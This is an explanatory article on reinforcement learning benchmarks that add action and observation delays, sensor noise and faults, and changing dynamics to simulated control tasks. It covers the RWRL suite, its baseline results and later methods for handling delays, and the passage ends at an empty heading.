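# Reinforcement learning benchmarks that add delays, noise, changing dynamics and safety constraints to simulated control

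## What a standard control benchmark leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Researchers compare learning methods on benchmarks, which for problems of movement and balance are mostly simulations of things like a pole on a cart, a two-legged walker or a humanoid body. Agents did very well on many of these benchmarks, but adoption of reinforcement learning on real systems lagged. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) attribute this mainly to differences between the experimental set-ups and the systems people want to control.

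Some benchmark suites are designed to narrow that gap inside the simulator. They start with a task that agents can already solve, called the nominal task, and add perturbations such as late actions, unreliable sensors, drifting physics and forbidden states. The best known is the Real-World Reinforcement Learning (RWRL) suite, which Google Research and DeepMind released in 2020. Robust-Gymnasium and Gym4ReaL followed in 2025, and RobustRLlib in 2026.

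### Cart-pole swing-up and its score

In cart-pole swing-up, a cart slides along a track and a pole hangs from a hinge on the cart. A motor pushes the cart left or right, but nothing turns the pole directly, so the agent has to rock the cart until the pole swings up and then keep it balanced. Four numbers describe the system at any instant: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed. At every time step the agent chooses the push, a number between −1 and 1.

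The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple ⟨S, A, p, r, γ⟩. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. The function p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of each next state, r gives the reward for a step, and γ is a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Cart-pole meets this condition because the four numbers and the push determine the next state.

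A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the return is the sum of rewards over an episode. During training, agents usually maximise a discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. Published scores are normally undiscounted sums.

Most of the perturbed tasks in the RWRL literature start from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that runs on the MuJoCo physics engine. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) defines nearly every reward to lie between 0 and 1 at each step and to come close to 1 at or near the goal. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so returns run from 0 to 1,000 on every benchmark task and learning curves for very different bodies share one scale. But a return of 500 may come from a mediocre gait kept up throughout or from a perfect one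 that lasted half the episode, and the total doesn't distinguish the two. In swing-up, even an excellent agent stays below 1,000 because the pole starts at the bottom and the first swings earn little reward.

Tassa and colleagues also included a task in their benchmarking set only if at least one learning agent had solved it. This does not guarantee that an agent can solve a perturbed version of the task. Long enough action delays or frequent enough sensor failures lower the best return any policy could reach, so a low return alone does not show that an agent is weak.

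The Control Suite is still in regular use. *V-Simba* (2026), a paper on learning control from images, treats it as a standard benchmark but leaves out its easy tasks because they are not challenging enough.

### What the nominal tasks take for granted

Sensing in a standard control benchmark is nearly perfect. Tassa and colleagues describe their tasks as strongly observable, which means that a single observation is enough to recover the state. But Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that the observations often omit part of the simulator's internal state, though experience shows that they suffice for control. The benchmark also has no delays. Each observation describes the present moment, each action takes effect in the next step, and the simulation pauses while the agent computes.

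Starting positions vary between episodes, to stop agents from memorising one sequence of pushes, but lengths, masses and friction stay the same. The 2018 suite contained an exception, a point-mass task that randomly changes how the controls map to directions in each episode. An agent without memory cannot solve it, and Tassa and colleagues left it out of the benchmarking set.

In a standard benchmark, a mistake only lowers the reward. Control Suite tasks have no terminal states, so a humanoid that falls over earns little for the rest of the episode but starts the next one undamaged. When a physical machine has no good simulator, the agent has to learn on the machine itself, where every exploratory action has real consequences. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, give data-centre cooling plants and the handling of deformable objects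 as examples of systems too complex to model properly. They add that owners of real systems seldom have a single number to maximise. Someone running a robot may care about speed, energy use and wear together, and may find out which of these matter only after the agent has sacrificed one of them.

### From rllab to nine challenges

Researchers were adding such difficulties to simulations before the RWRL suite. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2016) introduced rllab, a collection of 31 tasks. Fifteen were harder versions of five simple tasks, including cart-pole balancing and swing-up. One version withheld velocities, so the agent had to work out speed from successive positions. Another randomly changed the physical model every episode, for example by making a cart-pole's pole anywhere from half to one and a half times its normal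 length.

The remaining version both added Gaussian noise (random errors from a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the observations and delayed each action by three simulation frames. The delay was 0.15 seconds on the cart-pole tasks and 0.06 seconds on two faster-moving pendulum tasks. Duan and colleagues did not present this as new either; they cite similar tasks from a 2001 paper by Bram Bakker.

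They did assume that an agent needs memory for these tasks. On the clean tasks they mostly used feedforward networks, which compute an action from the current input alone. On the fifteen harder versions they used a small recurrent network, an LSTM with 32 units, which carries information from step to step. On cart-pole balancing with noise and delay, truncated natural policy gradient averaged 916 over all of training, compared with about 1,000 for a flawless episode and 101 for random actions. A closely related method, trust region policy optimisation, averaged only 606, although it had been the better of the two on the clean version. Balancing is an easy task because the pole starts nearly upright, but the result shows that an agent with memory can still do well under noise and delay together, and that its performance depends heavily on the algorithm.

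In their 2019 workshop paper, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues looked beyond sensors and actuators to everything they thought was keeping reinforcement learning out of products. They listed nine challenges, proposed a measure of success for most of them, and sketched how to modify the Control Suite's humanoid to pose all nine at once, for instance by queuing its actions before they reach the simulator. The paper contains no experiments. They warned that the possible perturbations are practically endless and that some would make a task impossible to learn.

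The table gives the nine in the order the authors adopted in 2020, with what the RWRL suite offers for each.

| Challenge | What the 2020 suite provides |
|---|---|
| Learning from limited samples | Measures of how much return an agent loses before it converges |
| Delays | Buffers that hold back actions, observations or rewards |
| Many state and action dimensions | Extra observations that contain only random numbers |
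| Constraints | Yes-or-no safety checks at every step |
| Partial observability and changing dynamics | Noise, stuck or dropped signals, altered physical parameters |
| Several or poorly specified objectives | A second objective mixed into the reward |
| Acting in real time | Delayed and repeated actions |
| Learning offline from fixed logs | Recorded data from partly trained agents |
| Explaining the policy to operators | Nothing |

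*A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges* (Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold, 2020) leaves out explainability on the grounds that the challenge is abstract and hard to define. The other eight challenges have different sources. For example, delays come from the machine, limited data from the learning problem, and conflicting objectives from the people who own the system.

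The list is based on the researchers' and their collaborators' experience applying reinforcement learning, not on a count of documented failures. That is a reasonable place to start, but it is weaker support for the 2019 paper's larger claim that an algorithm able to handle all nine would suit a vast number of real problems.

### The RWRL suite as software

The suite consists of wrappers, which are pieces of code that alter what passes between the agent and an existing Control Suite task. A researcher can make cart-pole respond 20 steps late by adding one setting to the command that loads the task, without changing the agent's code. Each wrapper's strength can be adjusted from no effect to a level at which no agent can learn, and researchers can combine several wrappers. The manual documents six groups of settings: constraints, delays, noise, physical parameters, added dimensions and multiple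 objectives. The 2020 paper describes seven wrappers. Ready-made Easy, Medium and Hard settings turn on most of the perturbations at once.

The wrappers cover eight tasks: cart-pole swing-up and balance, walker walk and run, quadruped walk and run, and humanoid stand and walk. The repository's description, Google Research's *Real-World Reinforcement Learning (RWRL) Challenge Framework* (2020), also lists a manipulator, marked as less tested. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues ran their experiments on four tasks, chosen to span a range of difficulty and size. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues published a journal version with the same definitions and design, *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, in *Machine Learning* in April 2021.

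### Two agents and one experimental design

Nearly all of the suite's published baselines come from two agents. *Distributed Distributional Deterministic Policy Gradients* (Barth-Maron, Hoffman et al., 2018) introduced one of them, D4PG. It trains a critic network to predict the return that follows an action, and adjusts a second network, the actor, towards actions for which the critic predicts higher returns. The critic predicts a distribution of possible returns instead of an average, and it learns from rewards several steps ahead and from stored past experience, which it samples selectively.

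Distributional maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (DMPO) trains a policy that outputs probabilities over actions rather than a single action. It repeatedly samples actions, gives more weight to those with high predicted returns, and trains the policy network to imitate the reweighted sample.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues picked these two because both performed at the top level on the Control Suite and they work in different ways. They left out two other popular algorithms, SAC and PPO, on the ground that thousands of further runs would cost the environment more than the added insight was worth. Without any perturbation the two agents reached these average returns:

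| Task | Observation size | Action size | D4PG | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 5 | 1 | 860 | 859 |
| Walker walk | 18 | 6 | 983 | 978 |
| Quadruped walk | 78 | 12 | 999 | 998 |
| Humanoid walk | 67 | 21 | 934 | 788 |

The walker's 18 is probably a mistake, since Tassa and colleagues give 18 as the size of its state and 24 as the size of its observation. Size alone does not determine difficulty. The quadruped has the longest observation of the four, but it learned faster than the walker, which Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute to the quadruped's stability on four legs.

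Each agent trained on each task for 30,000 episodes with each of five random seeds. At 1,000 steps an episode, one run is 30 million decisions, or about a week of uninterrupted movement at 50 decisions a second. The reported score is the mean return over the last 100 episodes of training. There is usually no separate test phase, because a real system seldom has a spare copy for testing.

In the delay experiments, the agent trains with the delay from its first episode, so its score measures how well it can learn to cope with a delay, not how badly an unprepared agent fails when one suddenly appears. Only in one experiment, on altered physics, was a policy trained on the nominal task and then tested on a changed version. Each algorithm's settings were chosen by grid search and reported to work well on the unperturbed task, with no such claim for the perturbed ones, so some of the drop in score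 under perturbation may come from settings that no longer fit.

Learning from limited samples is the only challenge that requires no perturbation, so its results belong with the baselines. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues take R\*, the best final average return that either agent (D4PG or DMPO) achieved, and find the episode K at which an agent settles near that level. To calculate the agent's regret, they divide the sum of its returns up to episode K by R\* and subtract the result from K. Regret can be read as the number of best-quality episodes lost along the way. D4PG had lower regret on all four tasks, by almost a factor of ten according to the paper. In their results section, the researchers describe DMPO as the less stable agent after convergence on every task except cart-pole, but in their conclusion they call it significantly more stable, so their comparison of stability is best set aside.

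A larger question about the perturbed scores is whether the agents had any memory. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues never say that they withheld history, but everything they report suggests they did. The settings list describes each policy network as three layers of 300, 300 and 200 units, a feedforward design, and mentions no recurrent layer, stack of recent observations or record of past actions. The text also defines the state as the information available to the agent at time t.

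Memory matters because several of the perturbations break the Markov condition. If actions take effect six steps late, the current observation does not include the six actions already chosen but not yet applied, and an agent that cannot remember them has to guess. The paper cites earlier work that fed recent history to a robot vehicle's controller so that it could learn the delay in its brakes, and it suggests that recurrent models could help with faulty sensors. It describes its own baseline as a naive learner not designed for these challenges. The scores therefore reflect both the difficulty of the perturbed tasks and the handicap of agents that, as far as the paper shows, had no memory. Duan and colleagues had taken care to remove that handicap in 2016.

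## Delays in acting, sensing and reward

Most physical systems respond late. Sensors and motors may run at a low rate, a safety check may alter an action before the machine carries it out, and some effects take time to appear. The RWRL suite simulates these delays with three settings, each a whole number of steps n. With an action delay, each action takes effect n steps after the agent chooses it. With an observation or reward delay, the agent receives each observation or reward n steps late.

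Liotet (2023), in *Delays in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes reward delay from sparse reward. Chess has a sparse reward because single moves are hard to score, and the only reward that is easy to define comes at the end of the game. Under a reward delay, every step has its own reward, but the agent has to work out which earlier action produced it. Liotet also lists delays that other researchers have modelled, from two steps for an autonomous vehicle to 63 steps for a system that controls the flow of a fluid. The length of a step depends on the machine. At 50 decisions a second, for example, 20 steps take 0.4 seconds.

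### The buffer, step by step

The suite places a queue between the agent and the simulator, and each item leaves the queue n steps after it enters. The table shows four steps of an episode with n = 3, once with an action delay and once with an observation delay.

| Step | Agent chooses | Action delay: agent sees | Action delay: takes effect | Observation delay: agent sees | Observation delay: takes effect |
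|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a₃ | s₃ | a₀ | s₀ | a₃ |
| 4 | a₄ | s₄ | a₁ | s₁ | a₄ |
| 5 | a₅ | s₅ | a₂ | s₂ | a₅ |
| 6 | a₆ | s₆ | a₃ | s₃ | a₆ |

Under the action delay, the queue at step 3 holds a₀, a₁ and a₂. The simulator carries out a₀, and a₃ joins the back of the queue. The agent chooses a₃ after seeing s₃, but the simulator carries it out in s₆. Under the observation delay, a₃ takes effect at once, in s₃, but the agent chose it after seeing only s₀. In both cases, a₃ takes effect three steps after the last state the agent saw, and the agent itself chose the three actions carried out in between.

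For this reason Liotet treats constant action and observation delays as equivalent and adds them. An agent with three steps of each, as in the combined benchmark's Easy setting, faces the same control problem as an agent with an action delay of six steps.

The equivalence fails when observations arrive late but rewards arrive on time, because each reward then gives the agent information about a state it has not yet seen. *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) rules out this case by assuming that rewards arrive together with observations. The RWRL suite sets the two delays separately, so the exception applies when only observations are delayed. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues write the reward under an observation delay as r(sₜ₋ₙ, aₜ), which is hard to reconcile with their own definition. If a buffer holds back only observations,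 the simulator still computes the reward from the true state sₜ.

### Slow computation

An agent can also cause a delay by computing slowly. Its latency is the time it takes to turn one observation into an action, and its throughput is the rate at which it can process observations. Running copies of the agent on several machines raises throughput but may not reduce latency.

The suite models latency with the action delay described above. It models low throughput with action repetition, where the agent chooses an action once every k steps and the system repeats it until the next choice. With k = 3, the system also applies the action from step 0 at steps 1 and 2. With k = 20, the agent makes 50 decisions in a 1,000-step episode.

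An agent with latency can still correct its course at every step, but each correction takes effect late. With action repetition, the agent acts on a fresh observation but loses fine control because it cannot change its action for the next k − 1 steps. If it observes the system only when it chooses an action, the current state and that action determine the probabilities of the state k steps later, so repetition preserves the Markov property and the agent doesn't need memory.

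### Why a delay calls for memory

An action delay breaks the Markov property for an agent without memory. Suppose a cart-pole with an action delay of three steps reaches the same positions and speeds twice, and the agent chooses the same push both times. If the queue of delayed actions holds three pushes to the left the first time and three to the right the second, the cart will move differently, even though the agent's observation and action are the same.

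Adding the last n actions to the agent's input restores it. For an action delay the augmented state is

xₜ = (sₜ, aₜ₋ₙ, …, aₜ₋₁),

and for an observation delay sₜ₋ₙ takes the place of sₜ. At each step the simulator applies the oldest action in the list to the state beside it, which gives the next state with the usual probabilities. The list then drops that action and gains aₜ. Everything in xₜ₊₁ therefore depends only on xₜ and aₜ. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) credits work from 1992 and 2003 with the proof that this conversion is always possible, and that an optimal policy for the augmented problem is optimal for the delayed one.

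Augmenting the state makes the problem much larger. With finite sets of states and actions, a delay of n steps produces |S| × |A|ⁿ augmented states. With three possible pushes and a delay of 20 steps, each original state becomes about 3.5 billion. With continuous actions the input grows more slowly, by n times the number of values in an action, but the humanoid's 67 observed numbers still become 487 at a delay of 20. The agent needs experience from all over this larger space to learn a good policy.

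In a deterministic simulator, an agent that knows an old state and every action since then can calculate the present state exactly, so a delay has little effect on its performance after the opening steps. Random disturbances make this exact calculation impossible. Liotet proves that longer delays lower the best return any policy can reach.

Karamzade, Kalsi and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models*, give a small example. An agent earns 1 per step in a good state, but at each step it slips with probability δ into a second state that calls for a different action. The wrong action there leads to a dead end with no further reward. Without a delay the agent sees the slip and recovers. With an observation delay of one step it cannot see the slip in time, and sooner or later it ends up in the dead end. The ratio of the best delayed value to the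 best undelayed value is

(1 − γ) / [(1 − γδ)(1 − γ(1 − δ))].

With γ = 0.99 and no randomness, the ratio is 1. A slip probability of 1% cuts it to about 0.51, and a probability of 50% cuts it to 0.04. How much a delay hurts performance therefore depends on how noisy the system is as well as on the delay's length.

### The 2020 sweeps

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained D4PG and DMPO with one kind of delay at a time. Action and observation delays ran from 0 to 20 steps, reward delays up to 100 steps, and action repetition up to 20. They plotted the results as curves and described them in words.

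Action and observation delays lowered returns by similar amounts, as the equivalence predicts. A three-step delay on its own left the agents close to their nominal return, but D4PG struggled at nine steps. Reward delays did much less harm, and on most tasks the return did not drop noticeably until the delay reached around 100 steps. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues attribute this to the agent's ability to credit a late reward to the action that earned it. It also helps that the agent still sees the present state and its actions take effect immediately. The humanoid was the exception, and its performance fell quickly as reward delays grew. The researchers suggest that it is less obvious which action deserves the credit on such a complicated body.

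Returns also fell as the agents had to repeat actions for longer. The quadruped tolerated repetition better than cart-pole and the walker. The researchers again attribute this to its stability and rank the humanoid as the least stable of the four bodies.

The agents behind these curves apparently had no record of their own recent actions, and the simulated bodies they controlled behave deterministically. Much of the performance lost to action and observation delays should therefore be recoverable, and later work has tried to recover it.

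### Methods for a fixed delay

The simplest remedy is to give the augmented state to a standard algorithm such as soft actor-critic (SAC). This works poorly when delays are long, so more recent methods are designed to keep the guarantees of the augmented state while learning on a smaller problem. Belief projection-based Q-learning (BPQL) gives the actor the augmented state but trains the critic's values on the original states. ADRL trains on an auxiliary task with a shorter delay and uses the result to speed up learning on the task with the long delay.

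Lee and colleagues shrink the augmented space for both the actor and the critic. They merge any two augmented states that imply the same probabilities for the present state. For example, two augmented states are merged if their different sequences of pushes would leave a cart-pole in the same position with the same speeds. Under deterministic dynamics, the merged problem has no more states than the original one, and the delay drops out of an upper bound on the number of samples Q-learning needs. With random dynamics, the merging is only approximate, but they bound the loss. Their version for continuous control beat strong augmentation-based methods on MuJoCo tasks, especially at long delays.

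A second family predicts the present state and then lets an ordinary policy act on the prediction. The probability distribution over present states, given the last observed state and the actions since, is called the belief. Most methods compute it recursively: a learned model predicts one step ahead, then takes its own prediction as the starting point for the next step. Errors pile up along the way. If each step adds an error of at most ε, and a small difference between two states can grow by a factor L per step, the total error after n steps can reach

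ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹).

With L = 1.1, that ceiling is about 11ε after 8 steps, 201ε after 32 and two million ε after 128.

*Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) predicts all the missing states at once instead of recursively. Its Directly Forecasting Belief Transformer (DFBT) predicts them from the last observed state and the actions and rewards since then. It learns from logs recorded without delay. SAC then learns to act on the forecasts, and its critic also uses them to look eight steps ahead.

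The table gives results for three MuJoCo bodies: a two-legged runner (HalfCheetah), a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. A score of 0 is the return of random actions, and 1 is the return of SAC without delay. In the last column, the delay varies at random between one step and the length shown.

| Task | Delay in steps | SAC with augmented input | BPQL | DFBT | DFBT, random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
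| HalfCheetah | 8 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| HalfCheetah | 32 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| HalfCheetah | 128 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Hopper | 8 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Hopper | 32 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Hopper | 128 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Walker2d | 8 | 0.44 | 1.07 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Walker2d | 32 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Walker2d | 128 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

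At a delay of eight steps, BPQL scores slightly higher than DFBT on all three bodies, so forecasting brings no benefit there. At 128 steps, DFBT is clearly the best, and every other method scores 0.15 or less. DFBT's score on HalfCheetah hardly changes between 8 and 128 steps, which suggests that something other than the length of the delay limits its performance. Scores can exceed 1 because they are measured against one algorithm's return, not the best attainable return.

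DFBT has an advantage over the augmentation-based methods because it starts with logs of delay-free behaviour that include expert runs. When it had to learn the forecasts from scratch during training, its scores with a 32-step delay fell to about 0.1 on all three tasks. The theory shows that direct forecasting gives a better guarantee if its error is small enough, but the evidence that the error is small comes from experiments.

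Forecasting all the states at once is also faster, which matters because slow computation adds to the delay. DFBT takes about 4 milliseconds per decision however long the delay is, while two of the recursive methods take 15 and 27 milliseconds at a delay of 128 steps.

### World models

A world model is a learned simulator that compresses the agent's observations into an internal, or latent, state and predicts how that state will change. The best-known family, Dreamer, trains its policy on sequences that the world model generates. Karamzade and colleagues adapted Dreamer to fixed observation delays in 2024 and compared several designs. The Extended agent chooses actions based on the last known latent state and the actions taken since then. The Latent agent runs the world model forward to estimate the present state. The Memoryless agent uses only the last known latent state.

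They tested these agents on the DeepMind Control Suite, including walker walk, one of the four tasks in the RWRL experiments:

| Walker walk, observation delay | Extended | Memoryless | Latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 878 | 916 | 874 |
| 5 steps | 790 | 623 | 531 |
| 10 steps | 519 | 462 | 278 |
| 20 steps | 382 | 340 | 173 |

The list of past actions helps most at five steps. At 20 steps the Extended agent's lead over the Memoryless one is within the experiment's margin of error, and both have lost more than half their return. The Extended agent still has the information it needs to cope with the delay, but evidently hasn't learned to use it. The Latent agent does worst at long delays because its one-step prediction errors accumulate. Cart-pole balance is much easier, and the Extended agent still scores 966 at ten steps and 800 at 20.

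### Random delays

Real delays vary, for instance when a robot receives its commands over Wi-Fi. *DEER* (Xia, Kong and colleagues, 2024) models a connection that drops messages. Observations normally arrive after a fixed delay, but each one has a set probability of being lost. When that happens, the agent's information becomes one step older, up to a maximum. The list of past actions therefore varies in length, which is awkward for a network with a fixed number of inputs. DEER uses an encoder to compress a list of any length into a fixed-size vector. Like DFBT, DEER trains this component in advance on delay-free logs.

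Observations with random delays can also arrive out of order. When each observation reveals the full state, the agent can use the newest and ignore older ones that arrive later. With a camera or other partial view, it can't ignore them, because a late observation may contain information that the newer one lacks. Karamzade, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays*, handle this case with DA-Dreamer, an agent that keeps the time stamp of every observation. At each step, it goes back to the earliest gap in its record and runs the world model forward to the present, correcting the estimate where it has an observation and relying on the model's prediction where it doesn't. When a late observation arrives, the agent repeats the calculation with the gap filled in.

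DA-Dreamer was tested on simulated robot-arm tasks with camera images, in episodes of only 50 steps. With delays of around 20 steps, it pressed a button behind a wall in 91% of episodes, compared with 12% for an agent that acted on the latest available image. It succeeded in every episode of a reaching task, while the simpler agent succeeded in 25%. Sliding a plate was harder, with success rates of 45% for DA-Dreamer and 5% for the simpler agent. Both agents closed a drawer in every episode, so a long delay does not make every task difficult.

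DA-Dreamer's results on MuJoCo bodies are more mixed than the paper's summary, which describes it as consistently ahead of its competitors. On HalfCheetah, it scored higher than Encoding, a method Wang, Han and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Addressing Signal Delay in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, with delays of 0 to 10 steps (4,985 to 4,189) but lower with delays of 0 to 20 steps (2,959 to 4,243). On the hopper, a simpler version of Dreamer that just stacks the received observations outperformed DA-Dreamer at both settings. DA-Dreamer's clearest win was on the humanoid, where it scored 1,854 with the shorter delays and 856 with the longer ones, well ahead of the other methods both times.

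DA-Dreamer also performed well under delays that differed from those in training. After it was trained on delays of 0 to 20 steps, its performance improved when delays were shorter and stayed stable when they ranged from 10 to 20 steps. An agent that gains nothing from shorter delays would be a poor choice, since engineers could get the same result by holding every observation until the maximum delay had passed.

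### Which delays agents can now handle

In the 2025 results on DFBT and its competitors, the best methods reach at least 90% of delay-free SAC's return on some tasks with fixed delays of up to about 32 steps. At eight steps, they pass that threshold on Walker2d and the hopper. At 32 steps, DFBT passes it on Pusher, Reacher and Swimmer. It also reaches 96% on Walker2d if it keeps adjusting its forecasts during training, though results varied widely between runs. BPQL comes close on the hopper with 89%. No method reaches 90% on HalfCheetah at any tested delay, or on Walker2d or the hopper at 128 steps. The limit is lower for random delays. With delays of up to eight steps, DFBT passes the threshold on Walker2d and nearly reaches it on the hopper, but it falls well short on both with delays of up to 32.

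These limits do not apply directly to the RWRL curves. In the MuJoCo versions of the hopper and humanoid tasks, an episode can end early when the body is in an unsafe position, while a Control Suite agent that falls can get up and continue. On the Control Suite, the 2024 world-model agents handled delays of ten steps on cart-pole balance but only about two on walker walk.

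## Noise, failing sensors and partial observability

A delayed sensor gives a correct reading late. Other sensors give wrong readings or none, and some quantities have no sensor. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give the examples of wear in motors and joints and deposits inside pipes, and add that a controller usually has no reading that shows whether its sensors work.

The standard model for such systems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) credits to a 1965 paper by Karl Johan Åström. A POMDP adds to an MDP a set Ω of possible observations and a function O(o | s) that gives the probability of observation o in state s. The system still moves between states according to p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), but the agent receives only oₜ. For example, without speed sensors, a pole balanced upright produces the same observation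 as one swinging through the upright position, even though the two call for different pushes.

The agent can often tell such states apart from its history, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ). As with delays, the agent can track a belief bₜ(s) over the possible states, here based on the whole history. After each action and observation, the belief changes to

bₜ₊₁(s′) ∝ O(oₜ₊₁ | s′) × Σₛ p(s′ | s, aₜ) bₜ(s).

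The sum predicts where the action has taken the system, and O then gives more weight to the states that fit the new observation. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) explains that an optimal policy doesn't need the whole history, only a sufficient statistic, which is a summary that keeps everything relevant to choosing an action. The belief is one such summary. Calculating it exactly takes too much computation for most simulated bodies, so agents learn an approximation.

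### What the suite does to the signals

The RWRL suite can add random noise to a signal, freeze it, replace it with zero, or add irrelevant signals alongside it. The table gives the range that Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested in 2020 and the values in the combined benchmark. For frozen and zeroed signals, p is the probability that the fault starts and L is its length in steps.

| Perturbation | Effect | Range tested | Easy | Medium | Hard |
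|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, on actions or observations | Adds a random number with standard deviation σ | σ up to 2.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Stuck sensor | Repeats the last reading for L steps | p up to 0.7, L up to 50 | 0.01, 1 | 0.05, 5 | 0.1, 10 |
| Dropped sensor | Gives zero for L steps | p up to 0.7, L up to 50 | 0.01, 1 | 0.05, 5 | 0.1, 10 |
| Dummy inputs | Adds inputs drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and σ = 1 | Up to 100 inputs | 10 | 20 | 50 |

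Each input fails independently of the others. The suite can also make actions stick or drop out, but the 2020 experiments covered only sensors.

Only some of these perturbations make a task partially observable. If the noise on actions is independent at each step, the current state and the chosen action still determine the probabilities of the next state, so the task remains an MDP with less predictable dynamics, and memory doesn't help. Dummy inputs also leave the true state observable. Noise on observations hides the state, and so do the two faults. When a fault lasts several steps, the observation also depends on earlier steps, so writing it as a function O(o | s) requires adding the frozen reading and the remaining length of each fault to the state s.

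The same σ applies to every input, whatever its natural range. The Control Suite reports the pole's angle as a sine and a cosine, which lie between −1 and 1, so noise with σ = 1 almost completely masks them. The strongest push the agent can choose is 1, and action noise with σ = 2.3 exceeds that in magnitude about two-thirds of the time.

Other suites define noise differently. In the example code on Robust Gymnasium's *Observation Disruptor* documentation page, the uniform-noise option draws a single random number and adds it to the whole observation. Because every input shifts by the same amount, an agent could in principle cancel part of the error by comparing inputs. An agent cannot do this in the RWRL suite, so scores under "observation noise" are not comparable between the two.

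### Results from 2020

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained D4PG and DMPO with one of these perturbations at a time and again published the results as curves. Dummy inputs had little effect on either agent. Both still reached their best final return on cart-pole, the walker and the quadruped, even though only five of cart-pole's 105 inputs carried information when 100 dummy inputs were added. They learned slightly more slowly on the walker. Independent random numbers are probably the easiest kind of irrelevant input to ignore, because they never correlate with reward for long and the network can learn to give them almost no weight. A real plant has hundreds of sensors that rise and fall together, which makes it harder to find the ones that matter.

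Action noise did limited harm to D4PG's performance on every body except the humanoid. This is plausible for heavy bodies, since random pushes in opposite directions partly cancel out before the body moves far. The humanoid falls over easily, so it has less time to recover.

Stuck and dropped sensors clearly lowered the final return. At the most extreme setting in the sweep (p = 0.7, L = 50), each input is faulty more than 97% of the time, so part of the curve covers tasks that no agent could do well. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues chose the much milder Easy values because agents still performed close to normal under each one separately.

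### Why short stuck faults did less harm

At low levels of failure, stuck sensors caused fewer problems than dropped ones. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues remark on this because they consider the underlying information to be the same. That is true for an agent with a good memory, which can recall the last valid reading in either case. These agents apparently had no memory, so they got an old reading from a stuck sensor but only a zero from a dropped one.

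Suppose a reading is at 1 and changes by 0.05 per step. If the sensor sticks for one step, the reading is off by 0.05, while a dropped reading is off by 1. After 20 steps, the stuck reading is also off by 1. The size of the error would explain why stuck sensors do less harm than dropped readings, and why this is true only when the faults are short.

The delay experiments support this explanation. While a sensor is stuck, its reading is between one and L steps old, so a short fault is like a short observation delay on one input. The same agents still performed well when every input was only three steps late.

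There was also reason to expect the opposite result, that dropped sensors would be easier to handle than stuck ones. A continuous reading is almost never exactly zero, so an agent could use a zero to detect that a sensor has failed, but it can't distinguish a stuck value from any other reading unless it remembers the previous one. The agents may have been unable to use zeros this way, since a network whose output changes smoothly responds to a zero much as it does to valid readings close to it.

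The 2020 experiments did not vary the value that replaces a lost reading, so they can't show whether the harm depends on the size of the resulting error. If it does, replacing a reading with zero should do little harm when the quantity normally stays near zero, as a balanced pole's angular speed does. An engineer could then also reduce the effect of short dropouts simply by repeating the last reading received.

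### How often every sensor works

Small fault probabilities add up when a body has many sensors. A working input lasts about 1/p steps before it fails, and the fault then lasts L steps. The input is therefore faulty for a fraction of the time equal to roughly

L / (1/p + L) = pL / (1 + pL).

With one type of fault switched on, each input is wrong 1% of the time at Easy, 20% at Medium and 50% at Hard. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues count 18 inputs for the walker. All 18 are correct at once about 84% of the time at Easy (0.99 to the power of 18), 2% at Medium and four times in a million steps at Hard. If the walker actually has 24 inputs, as Tassa and colleagues' figures suggest, the Easy and Medium shares fall to 79% and 0.5%.

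The combined benchmark switches on both types of fault at once. If they strike independently, these are the shares of time with every sensor working:

| Task | Inputs | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole swing-up | 5 | 91% | 11% | 0.1% |
| Walker walk | 18 | 70% | 0.03% | Almost never |
| Humanoid walk | 67 | 26% | Almost never | Almost never |

At Medium, the walker gets a fully correct observation only about once every three episodes, and at Hard only four or five of its 18 inputs are correct at a typical moment. The same setting is much harsher on a body with many sensors, so it is risky to compare bodies by how much performance they lose at Medium.

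The manual doesn't specify whether a new fault can start while an old one is running. If it can, and the count of L steps then restarts, an input is clean with probability (1 − p)ᴸ. For the walker at Medium with one type of fault, this changes the 2% to 1%, which doesn't affect the conclusion. These figures also don't directly measure lost return, because some inputs matter little and others carry overlapping information, so a policy can often work with one or two wrong.

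### How memory helps

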